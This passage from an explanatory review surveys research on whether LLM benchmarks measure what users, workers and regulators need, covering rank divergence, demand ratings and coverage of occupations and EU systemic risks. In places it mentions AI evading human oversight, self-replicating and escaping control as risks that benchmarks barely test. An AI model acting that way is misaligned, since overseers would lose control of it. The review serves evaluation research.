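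The number of items also matters. Suppose a search returns 30 items and the dedicated test has 1,000. A ranking based on 30 items would differ somewhat from the full ranking even if all 30 came from the dedicated test. Diddee and colleagues therefore calculated two values of tau, each averaged over 50 random draws:

- τ_gold compares the ranking on the full dedicated test with the ranking on a random sample from it, about as large as the set of retrieved items.
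- τ_ret compares the ranking on the retrieved items with the ranking on a random sample of the same size from the dedicated test.

rank divergence = τ_gold − τ_ret

If τ_gold is 0.8 and τ_ret is 0.3, the divergence is 0.5, which is too large to attribute to the small number of items. But if τ_gold is only 0.4, the same τ_ret gives a divergence of 0.1, so the retrieved items agree with the dedicated test almost as well as a small sample of that test would.

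The divergence was small for some use cases, so a practitioner could have used the retrieved items in place of the dedicated test. For others it was large, and τ_ret was sometimes near zero or negative. For the Hindu religion, for example, models that ranked at the top of BIG-bench's Hindu_Knowledge task could rank near the bottom on items from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models complete a passage.

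Part of the divergence comes from how the two values are calculated. τ_ret compares two small, noisy samples, while τ_gold compares one such sample with the full test, so τ_ret would tend to be lower even if the retrieved items were just as good. Diddee and colleagues also compared pairs of small samples from the dedicated test, which is a fairer standard. The results were close to τ_gold for most use cases, so the difference in calculation is unlikely to explain the largest divergences.

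Two other choices are more serious concerns. Diddee and colleagues kept only the use cases whose items people had rated at least partially relevant on average, but a set with half relevant and half irrelevant items would pass. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from off-topic items. According to the paper's appendix, they also chose the wording of each use case separately for each model, picking the one whose retrieved items gave that model its highest accuracy. Models may therefore have been tested on different items, and a model with an easy set would have moved up the ranking.

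Agreement was better for the 58 topics taken from MMLU and BIG-bench, where scores on retrieved items had a reasonable to high correlation with scores on each topic's own test. This comparison is easier because those tests were part of the collection, so the search could return the same items.

### Three reasons for reversed rankings

Diddee and colleagues read the retrieved items and identified three common causes of reversals.

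Two items on the same topic can measure different things because their format or scoring rule differs. A question in the Hindu_Knowledge task asks which gods are associated with a flying elephant. The matching HellaSwag item is about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, and a model may be able to complete it sensibly without knowing anything about the religion. Both benchmarks count correct answers, so these two items differ in format rather than scoring rule. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, uses a different scoring rule. Diddee and colleagues compared each answer with one from another small model, Ministral 8B, and gave one point for a win and none for a tie or a loss. A model that writes appealing answers could do well under that rule and still do badly on multiple-choice questions.

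Another cause is that the name of a skill can mean different things. For "solving puzzles", the dedicated test describes a row of coloured objects on a desk, and the model must count the objects to the right of the pencil that aren't gold. The retrieved item, from AlpacaEval, is a beginner's request for help with a crossword. A company building a puzzle tutor would care more about the crossword request, while one building a warehouse robot might care more about the row of objects.

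The last cause is a shift from recalling a concept to applying it in context, although the example for "writing programs" is closer to a shift from an isolated exercise to a realistic situation. The HumanEval task is to write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, which takes more than recall because the code has to work. In the retrieved item, from the instruction-following benchmark InfoBench, a job candidate has found an algorithm for the interviewer's coding question.

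The two puzzle items differ in both their scoring rules and the skill they test, as do the two programming items. Reading the items therefore can't show how much each cause contributed. Separating the causes would require changing one thing at a time, as Haznitrama and colleagues did when they gave models the same puzzles with and without answer options.

### A faulty test or two different skills?

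When two tests of "reasoning" rank models differently, at least one may be faulty, or both may be sound tests of different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, point out that a low correlation between tests fits either explanation. In psychology, researchers can compare a new test with an established one, but few if any AI benchmarks have been checked thoroughly enough to serve as the established test.

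Desai and colleagues therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks meant to measure similar concepts. They also checked whether tests of different skills agree less than tests of the same skill, a property called discriminant validity.

Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly, while capability benchmarks often agreed even when they were meant to measure different things. For example, rankings on two reasoning benchmarks were often no more alike than rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Models' abilities tend to rise together, so agreement between two reasoning benchmarks is weak evidence that either measures reasoning in particular. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format or scoring rule agreed more than benchmarks of the same concept,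 which supports Diddee and colleagues' first explanation.

The groups are broad because some benchmark papers describe their aims less precisely than others. Some weak correlations may therefore come from grouping tests that were not meant to measure exactly the same thing.

Desai and colleagues conclude that accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, may measure reasoning instead. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. The researchers also note that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so a buyer who relies on it may learn little about bias.

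Tests of persuasion can measure different skills under the same name. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran adapted versions of nine published tests on the same 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. In one test, a model tries to convince a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for donations. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

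Eight of the nine tests gave consistent rankings when Dementaviciute and colleagues split each test's items in half. The average rank correlation between those eight was only 0.25, and given their consistency, noise probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but tests of manipulation didn't agree with those tests or with each other. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only eight tests.

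Refusals accounted for part of the disagreement. A model that refused to play the con artist scored zero, the same as one that tried and failed, and this lowered the agreement by about a quarter. The scores therefore reflect both ability and willingness to persuade. A health agency choosing a model for a vaccination campaign could reject a suitable one that scored low only because it refused to play a con artist.

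Rankings can also diverge because the models are nearly tied. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranks 21 models on how well they judge other models' answers. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on the MT-Bench benchmark and 19th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 16th and 5th. The benchmarks measure different things, since MT-Bench is about which answers people prefer and JudgeBench is about which are objectively correct. But the 21 models' scores also spanned only 13.5 percentage points on MT-Bench, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench. When scores are that close, a small difference can move a model several places.

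When two tests rank models in opposite orders, a practitioner should look at the scores as well as the ranks. If the models' scores are close, the reversal may not matter. If they are far apart and each test gives stable results, the practitioner can read some items from both tests and use the one closer to the intended work. This doesn't require deciding which test measures "real" reasoning or persuasion.

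*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends that researchers who want to make a general claim about a skill start from a theory of how abilities relate to one another, an approach that goes back to Cronbach and Meehl. For instance, the theory might predict that models with good reasoning also have good working memory. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the theory or one of the tests needs revising.

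Averaging many benchmarks only partly makes up for flaws in the individual benchmarks. Kearns argues that combining many separate measurements of mathematical reasoning should improve the estimate, even if each benchmark has problems. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, but it doesn't remove a fault that all the benchmarks share. If the benchmarks measure different skills, the average may not describe any one skill well.

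### Rating what each item demands

Comparing rankings can reveal that two tests differ, but not which abilities each one requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, addressed this by rating the items themselves. Their method is called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. (A version of the paper has since appeared in Nature, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.)

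ADeLe uses 18 rubrics, each describing six levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high), with three example items per level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it.

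GPT-4o read each item with one rubric at a time, reasoned step by step and assigned a level. It rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. One example in the paper is a classic psychology puzzle in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

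Each step up the scale is supposed to mean that only about a tenth as many people could solve the item. For knowledge, the levels roughly correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. This rule of thumb is based on education statistics, not on results from people who attempted the items.

The rubric for time covers the difficulty that length adds to a task, even when the task requires no harder skill. Suppose an item contains ten simple additions and a model must get them all right. Each addition is as easy as it would be alone, but a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of such items (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Someone who saw only the 60% might conclude that the model is bad at arithmetic.

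### Sensitivity and specificity

Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. A benchmark is sensitive if it has items across the different levels of the claimed skill. If all the items are at level 2, the benchmark can't distinguish a model that can handle level 3 from one that can handle level 5. A benchmark is specific if its items don't demand other skills. Otherwise a model may, for example, fail a logic test because it doesn't know enough law.

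Zhou and colleagues judge both properties from charts of how many items each benchmark has at each level. They name several benchmarks that fall short.

| Benchmark | Skill it claims to measure | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Not specific: also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities |
| LiveBench Reasoning | Logical and spatial reasoning | Not specific: similar extra demands |
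| TempReason, TimeDial, TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Not sensitive: narrow range of levels |

The evidence behind these verdicts is uneven. ADeLe has 408 items from the Civil Service Examination but only 56 from LiveBench Reasoning. None of the 18 rubrics covers reasoning about time, so the verdict on the three time benchmarks rests on related abilities such as logic. These benchmarks may have a wide range of difficulty that the rubrics don't capture.

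Items with low specificity, which test several skills at once, can still be useful to the user. A legal team needs a model that can read a long contract, recall the law and reason about both, so items that require all three may predict how well the model does that work better than pure logic puzzles. These items become a problem when someone treats the score as a measure of logic alone, or when the other skills they test differ from those the job requires.

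ADeLe also found that few items make high demands on verbal expression, social understanding or spatial reasoning. High demands on verbal expression are rare partly because Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, since an LLM judge can't grade these reliably. They also excluded benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level already scored 75% or more. The result therefore doesn't show that the field lacks writing tests. AlpacaEval, for example, tests models on open-ended requests.

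### How far people agreed with the ratings

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate 50 items on each rubric, with three people per item. The raters then discussed large disagreements until they reached a consensus and settled small ones by majority vote. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random ratings, agreement among the people's original ratings averaged 0.83. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, and ranged from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression.

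On a scale with six levels, an index of 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of roughly one level. That is accurate enough to tell an easy benchmark from a hard one, but not to be sure whether a particular item is at level 3 or level 4. The five raters were also authors on the paper and may have shared an understanding of the rubrics that outsiders would lack. Some disagreed at first because an item was beyond their expertise or because they had misread a term.

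Agreement between people and GPT-4o shows that they read the rubrics in similar ways, but not that the levels correspond to what makes an item hard for a model.

### Do the ratings predict success on new tasks?

Zhou and colleagues tested this by trying to predict which items a model would solve. For each of 15 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the 18 ratings and the chance that a guess would be wrong. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the item, one a language model (Llama 3.1 8B) fine-tuned for the task and the other based on embeddings.

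The table shows how often a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
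| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The demand ratings predicted success no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new ones. On new benchmarks, their predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by 3.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.1 for the trained language model. A practitioner whose tasks don't resemble any benchmark would therefore learn more from the demand ratings than from the other two methods, although the ratings would still put about one pair in four in the wrong order.

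The predictions were least reliable for the models most like today's. The figure for GPT-4o fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks, but the figure for o1, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because there were too few very hard items. o1 solved 84% of all the items and still had a fair chance of solving items at level 5. Current models are much stronger, so the scale needs more levels and harder items, as Zhou and colleagues propose.

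Good predictions also don't show that all 18 rubrics measure separate things. Zhou and colleagues found that six of them predict success about as well as all 18. Some ratings also tend to rise and fall together, and two pairs have correlations above 0.8.

The ratings can also provide a measure of a model's ability that depends less on the mix of items. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a rubric as the level at which it solves half the items, provided that nothing else about the items is harder. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and solved 62% of the relevant items. Filling the test with copies of the hardest items would lower the model's score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. A practitioner could rate a few of their own tasks and look for demands that exceed the model's abilities.

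This would only partly help the Go team. Computer science shares a knowledge rubric with mathematics, logic and statistics, and no rubric separates programming languages. A Go problem and a Python problem could therefore have identical ratings even if a model is much worse at Go. The team would still have to search for Go problems first. It could then use the ratings to check whether those problems are as demanding as its own work.

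## How do benchmarks compare with what people do and what regulators ask about?

A search for Go problems covers only one team's use case. To find the needs that benchmarks neglect overall, researchers start from a list compiled independently of benchmarks, such as a government's list of occupations or a regulator's list of risks. A language model assigns each benchmark item to one or more entries on the list, and people check a sample of the assignments. The researchers then compare each entry's share of the items with its share of people's work or of their requests to AI. Risks have no such share, so the researchers count the items under each risk instead.

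In the formula for the error in a benchmark score, b_f is the share of benchmark items and u_f is the share of work. Comparing the two can reveal a benchmark gap, but we also need the model's success rates to tell whether the gap makes a score too high.

The result also depends on how finely the list divides the subject. A hundred Python problems fully cover a list whose only entry is programming. If the list instead has an entry for each of 20 languages, the same problems cover 5% of it.

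### What people ask AI to do

Evidence about how people use AI comes from conversation logs and surveys. Anthropic, for example, matched more than four million prompts to its chatbot Claude with tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their duties. Such a log records what people typed, but it covers only one company's users and gives the most weight to the heaviest users. A survey can give each person equal weight but relies on self-reports.

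Miller and Tang (2025) used both in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*. They began with job tasks from a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers, choosing those that the study's researchers had rated as taking half as long with ChatGPT. They sorted these tasks into six capabilities. They then took the 100 most common tasks in Anthropic's data, which account for just over half of prompts, and assigned each to at least one capability. For each capability, they looked for benchmarks first among those that AI companies report and then more widely. The last column of the table gives the benchmark they considered closest to real use for each capability.

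| Capability | Example | Share of use in the top 100 tasks | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Writing efficient code | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | Suggesting improvements to an email | 58.9% | None found |
| Generation | Writing a web page for a bakery | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena, creative writing |
| Information retrieval | Finding the current price of mangoes | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
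| Summarization | Giving an author's main arguments | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Data structuring | Changing the style of a reference list | 4.0% | None found |

The shares add up to 187% because a task can belong to several capabilities.

The lack of a benchmark for reviewing work looks like a very large gap partly because of how Miller and Tang assigned labels. They read task descriptions rather than users' prompts and made up a plausible request for each task. They counted one task, modifying existing software to correct errors, as both technical assistance and reviewing work. But they assigned each benchmark only to the capability it tests most directly, so SWE-bench, in which models fix reported problems in real software, counts only as technical assistance. If benchmarks could also have had two labels, SWE-bench would have covered some of the reviewing work. The gap is more convincing for reviewing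 emails and essays.

Their search also dates from May 2025, and other benchmarks now test parts of both missing capabilities. JudgeBench tests how well models judge other models' answers. One task in *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has an agent cross-check several years of water-quality data against official guidance before assembling material for publication. These are only partial substitutes, because a model that can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one may still be poor at editing a colleague's email.

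Logs and surveys can also differ widely on who uses AI. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of employees who use AI at work have non-technical jobs, yet nearly two-thirds of the use in Anthropic's top tasks involves technical assistance. Miller and Tang suggest that developers may send more prompts because they go back and forth with the model. If 12% of users sent 65% of the prompts, each of them would send about 14 times as many as each of the other users. This is only an illustration, because the survey and the log cover different people and not everyone who needs technical help is a developer. Benchmarks weighted by prompts would mostly cover technical problems, and weighting them by people instead would add much more everyday writing and summarizing.

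*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) applies the same method to a single subject, comparing benchmark questions about climate change with questions people put to chatbots. The benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, whereas users want broader knowledge that they can apply, with structured explanations. A city planner could therefore learn little from a climate benchmark about how well a model gives practical advice. The paper also found that the topics in the latest full report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change closely match what users ask about, so benchmark makers could use that report to choose topics. The user data come from people who agreed to share their conversations, mostly in English, and other users may ask for different things.

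### What people do at work

Government lists of occupations are a more stable basis for comparison, because they include work whether or not anyone uses AI for it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, which are grouped into 23 job families, such as management or legal work. The paper also used O*NET's separate list of 41 work activities, such as "getting information", which occur in many jobs.

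Many of the tasks are near-copies of one another. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) supply 68% of the tasks. To save money, Wang and colleagues drew tasks from each large benchmark in small batches until further batches added hardly any new entries. This left 10,288 tasks, which GPT-5 assigned to job families and activities.

They measured coverage as

coverage = entries with at least one item / all entries on the list

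By this measure, the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the list of occupations and 85.4% of the list of activities. The formal definition counts paths through the whole hierarchy, from job families down to individual occupations and tasks. But the published figures fit a much coarser count, since 13 of 23 job families is 56.5% and 35 of 41 activities is 85.4%. Each benchmark's occupation figure is also a multiple of 1/23. GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, has one of the highest at 47.8%, or 11 of the 23 job families.

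It seems that one item is enough for a whole job family to count as covered, so thirteen well-chosen items could score as high as all 43 benchmarks combined. For example, business and financial operations would count as covered if a single task involved accounting, but a budget analyst would learn almost nothing from that. The 56.5% score is best read as a sign that ten job families had no tasks at all.

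The shares of tasks are more informative. Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues put it at only 7.6% of US employment. The true imbalance is probably larger, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) puts the employment share at 3.4%. The Bureau gave the same figure for May 2024, the year of the data that Wang and colleagues used, so it is unclear why their figure is higher.

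The table shows three job families that Wang and colleagues consider neglected. Its employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and its other figures come from Wang and colleagues.

| Job family | Share of US employment | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 7.2% | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.7% | 71% | 0.7% |
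| Legal | 0.8% | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column gives shares of 19,179 assignments. There are more assignments than sampled tasks, presumably because most tasks belong to more than one job family.

Management would need about five times as many assignments to match its share of employment. The gap for law is much smaller, at half a percentage point, because few people work in law. A law firm may still find that about 60 assignments in its field are too few, but that is a separate problem from a mismatch with employment.

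The figure for law is also very uncertain. People who checked samples of GPT-5's assignments agreed with about nine in ten. Some tasks are ambiguous, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing. With error rates like that, the real share for law could easily be half or double 0.3%. Such errors are much less likely to explain why computing's share is so much larger than any other field's.

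The comparison covers only some agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks of single questions and answers, which they acknowledge already test many small parts of the work that agent benchmarks neglect. Wang's separate count of benchmark papers shows that the number of agent benchmarks is also growing fast. The 0.3% figure therefore doesn't mean that no tests of legal skills exist.

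Even when benchmarks cover a job family well, their tasks may be simpler than the work. Wang and colleagues broke agents' recorded attempts into steps and found that most tasks outside computing, business and office work had no more than six. They also found that 27.0% of tasks required only one activity from the list, whereas people's jobs usually combine several.

In their results for activities, benchmarks concentrate on "getting information" and "working with computers", which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment after weighting by how important each activity is in each job. The average across the 41 activities is 2.4%, so neither is unusually rare at work. The imbalance is that benchmarks give these two so much attention and give very little to interacting with other people, which is part of nearly every job and most of what many managers do.

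### Is employment the right yardstick?

Benchmarks don't need to match employment exactly. Preparing and serving food accounts for 8.8% of US jobs, for instance, and an agent that works through a web browser can't do most of that work. Wang and colleagues therefore also look at how digital each job family is and at its total wages. Management looks even more neglected when they count wages. But they point out that software can speed up work in many other fields, which is a reason to test programming more than its share of jobs would suggest.

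How people use AI supports a different weighting. Technical assistance is the most common capability in Miller and Tang's figures, which makes the benchmarks' emphasis on computing look much more reasonable. But usage depends partly on what models already do well. If models are poor at a manager's work, managers will ask for less help with it, and the low usage will make the lack of benchmarks for it seem harmless. Employment figures don't have this problem, at least for now.

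A third option is to ask workers what they would like to delegate. Li and colleagues built JobBench from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over each duty of their occupation. They selected 35 occupations with an average rating above 3, prioritizing those with the highest total wages, and wrote 130 tasks based on the duties workers most wanted to delegate.

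This can lead to very different tasks for the same job. Reporters most wanted help checking facts against books, news files and public records. GDPval's task for reporters is to edit a story from a prepared packet of sources, so the checking is largely done before the model starts. GDPval covers more job families than almost any other benchmark by Wang and colleagues' measure, but a newsroom would learn little from its score about how well a model checks facts.

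JobBench also offers some evidence on whether the neglect of management matters. Li and colleagues ran eight Claude models in Anthropic's coding tool and six GPT models in OpenAI's. All 14 scored lower on management than on computer and mathematical work, by about 10 points on average. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 0.4 points lower (38.8% on management and 39.2% on computer and mathematical work). The management tasks may be harder, and the main set has only 65 tasks across all fields. Still, for most of these models, a prediction of management performance based on the computing score would have been too high.

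Filling such gaps by hand is expensive. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had AI agents write and grade practical exams for tasks in management, finance and business, and computing. Exams like these could extend coverage quickly, provided someone checks that they resemble the work people do.

None of these yardsticks is right for every purpose. A government that wants to know how AI might affect the labour market needs data on employment and wages. A company choosing a model for its reporters needs to know which tasks they would give it, and national averages are a poor guide to that.

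### What European regulators ask about

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess "systemic risks", meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale. As Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, the law doesn't specify which technical tests count as evidence. An accompanying Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025, gives priority to four risks:

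- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with large cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour
- loss of human control over AI

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well common benchmarks cover a more detailed list from the Code. The list has 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities) and nine propensities (things it tends to do, such as making up facts). The researchers reviewed what five large AI developers report and chose five widely used benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and BBQ. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts.

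Researchers counted 194,955 questions in the six benchmarks. They labelled a sample of 597 by hand and compared their labels with those from three language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched theirs most closely, with agreement scores of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). The researchers then used the model to label every question.

| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
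|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

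For the last column, Prandi and colleagues averaged the shares for the six benchmarks, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one. TruthfulQA, for example, contributes 93% to the average for hallucination and BBQ 7%. They describe these as shares of the questions relevant to the Code, but dividing their counts by all the questions in each benchmark reproduces the 61.6% and 31.2% exactly. The shares can add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

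### How far the labels can be trusted

The 61.6% mostly reflects the number of factual questions in the benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues counted a question as a test of hallucination if a wrong answer would be a false statement, and 88,648 questions from MMLU met that definition. They acknowledge that it does not separate not knowing an answer from making one up. Only 738 questions come from TruthfulQA, but those were designed to get models to repeat falsehoods.

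Some other labels are harder to defend. The judge marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, but none in the other five benchmarks. An expert knowledge exam seems unlikely to test that tendency in three-quarters of its questions. The judge also labelled 6,649 MMLU questions as tests of processing several kinds of media, although they are all text. Prandi and colleagues themselves call that figure misleading.

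They also combined the labels into a coverage figure for each of the four risks, which was 88.2% for harmful manipulation and 0.4% for loss of control. But the 88.2% is the sum of the counts for hallucination, bias and three other labels, so a question with two of these labels counts twice. It also includes ordinary history questions as evidence about manipulation, because a model could answer them falsely. The real coverage of manipulation must be far lower. Only 642 questions had the label for manipulating, persuading or deceiving people.

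Prandi and colleagues' count of 115,700 questions for MMLU is suspicious too. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) dataset*, a catalogue entry from the German research library TIB, lists 15,908 questions. TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*, a page on loading the dataset, lists another 99,842 auxiliary training questions. The total is 115,750, within 50 of Prandi and colleagues' count. About half of all the questions they analysed therefore seem to be training material, which doesn't count towards a model's MMLU score.

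Removing the training questions would have a limited effect on the averages, because MMLU is only one of six benchmarks. Whatever MMLU's true share of hallucination questions, the average across the six would stay between 49% and 66%. Topics with no questions would still have none, but the small number of questions on cyberattacks and weapons could shrink, since 45 of those 48 come from MMLU.

A zero could also mean that the judge missed the relevant questions. The hand-labelled sample does little to rule this out, because if the judge's counts are right, a sample of that size has only about a 15% chance of including any question about cyberattacks, weapons or autonomy. The high agreement between the judge and the researchers therefore comes from common labels such as hallucination and is almost no evidence of accuracy on the rare ones. The judge seems to have applied the weapons label narrowly.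 MMLU has a section on virology, as Miller and Tang mention, but only 16 of its questions received that label. This may be sensible, because knowing ordinary virology is a long way from building a weapon, but a stricter regulator might count such knowledge as relevant.

The zeros for evading oversight and self-replication are nevertheless easy to believe, because a model does these things over many steps with access to tools, and a multiple-choice exam can hardly test them.

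### What the zeros leave open

The choice of benchmarks matters more than any labelling errors. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, which they considered less relevant to safety. But the Code's list includes automated AI research, which requires a lot of programming. MLE-Bench, a public test of machine-learning engineering, had existed since 2024 and is among the agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues analysed. Prandi and colleagues' six benchmarks also do not include SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use. It appears in the paper's own table of benchmarks that companies report, and its name suggests a connection to biological risk.

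Prandi and colleagues reply that they never claimed to cover every safety test. They know that companies commission specialised evaluations from outside groups such as METR, often in confidence, but they argue that regulators and the public can't rely on evidence they can't see. This is a reasonable point about accountability, but it is different from the claim that nobody tests for these capabilities.

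The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headline figures suggest. A regulator who saw only a model's scores on these six benchmarks would know practically nothing about its ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, or to escape human control.

### Starting from the risks

Emmerson and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They used MIT's database of AI risks to link each of the Code's four main risks to specific harms, then looked for public benchmarks that test for those harms. Their EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, from September 2026, rates 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks.

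All four risks, including loss of control, have at least some items. This is consistent with Prandi and colleagues' zeros, because the index uses different benchmarks and a much shorter list of risks. Because the list has only four entries, loss of control counts as covered if there are tests for deception, even if none of them involves self-replication. The 23 job families have the same problem.

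Coverage also varies between the risks, as Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge. Two language models graded 12,039 responses, of which 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 concerned loss of control. These counts don't give each risk's exact share of the index, because fixed rules grade some of the items. When people checked the grading, their sample included five responses on loss of control.

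The index adds variety by presenting each item in four altered forms, such as a paraphrase or a more casual version, and in a longer scenario with invented documents and some pressure on the model. A reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of 96 altered items still tested the original harm, but only 67% did for manipulation.

Users of the index can see either a model's average score, where higher means safer, or a worst-case score that counts only its lowest result on each item. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash both average about 72, but Llama's worst-case score is 36 and Qwen's is 49, a 13-point difference that does not appear in the averages.

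Part of any such fall is arithmetic. Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time to each of five versions of a request, independently of the others. Its average is 90%, but it responds safely to all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), even if no single version is especially dangerous. The lower number is the relevant one when an attacker can keep rewording a request.

The index mainly measures how models behave, while much of the Code's list is about what they are able to do. To bring in ability, Emmerson and colleagues let users adjust a weight *w* between 0 and 1 in the formula

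score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where *s* is the safety score and *c* is the model's result on a general intelligence index. Take a capable model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and a weaker one with 60 and 20. At *w* = 0, the capable model leads by 80 to 60. At *w* = 0.5, the weaker model leads by 69 to 57, because it is less able to do harm. But general intelligence is only a rough substitute for the specific abilities the Code asks about. Two models with the same *c* could differ greatly in how much they could help someone build a weapon, and the formula would treat them alike.

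Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 volunteers to explore the index and rate how well they understood it. Twenty felt they understood what the scores meant, but only ten felt they understood what the scores did not represent.

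## Can gaps be found without naming them in advance?

A team can search for Go problems because it already knows that it needs Go. Likewise, a list of occupations or risks can only reveal gaps in coverage of the occupations or risks it includes. A company building a customer-service assistant might check benchmarks for product questions and a polite tone, but never think to look for items that test whether a model asks for missing information before it answers.

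Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, start from concepts inside a language model instead of a list someone wrote. Their method, Competency Gaps, gives each concept one score for how much a benchmark's items involve it and another for how well the model does on those items.

### Concepts inside a model

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) in a text into a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents each idea with many numbers that it also uses for other ideas.

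A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites such a list as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary. It is trained to rebuild the original list as accurately as possible, with a penalty for using many entries at once. Many entries correspond to something a person would recognise, such as cooking times or palindromes. To label an entry, researchers show a language model the texts in which that entry is most active and ask what the texts have in common. Bohacek and colleagues call the entries concepts, and their dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has more than 45,000 of them.

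The autoencoder reports how active each concept is on each token. Competency Gaps averages this over the tokens of an item, so that long items don't count for more, and adds up the averages for all the items in a benchmark. Then

coverage score = concept's total activation / average total over all concepts

Suppose there are only three concepts, with totals of 6, 3 and 0. Dividing each total by the average, 3, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows what happens if the benchmark's makers add more arithmetic items and change nothing else.

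| Concept | Total before | Score before | Total after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6 | 2 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Dates | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
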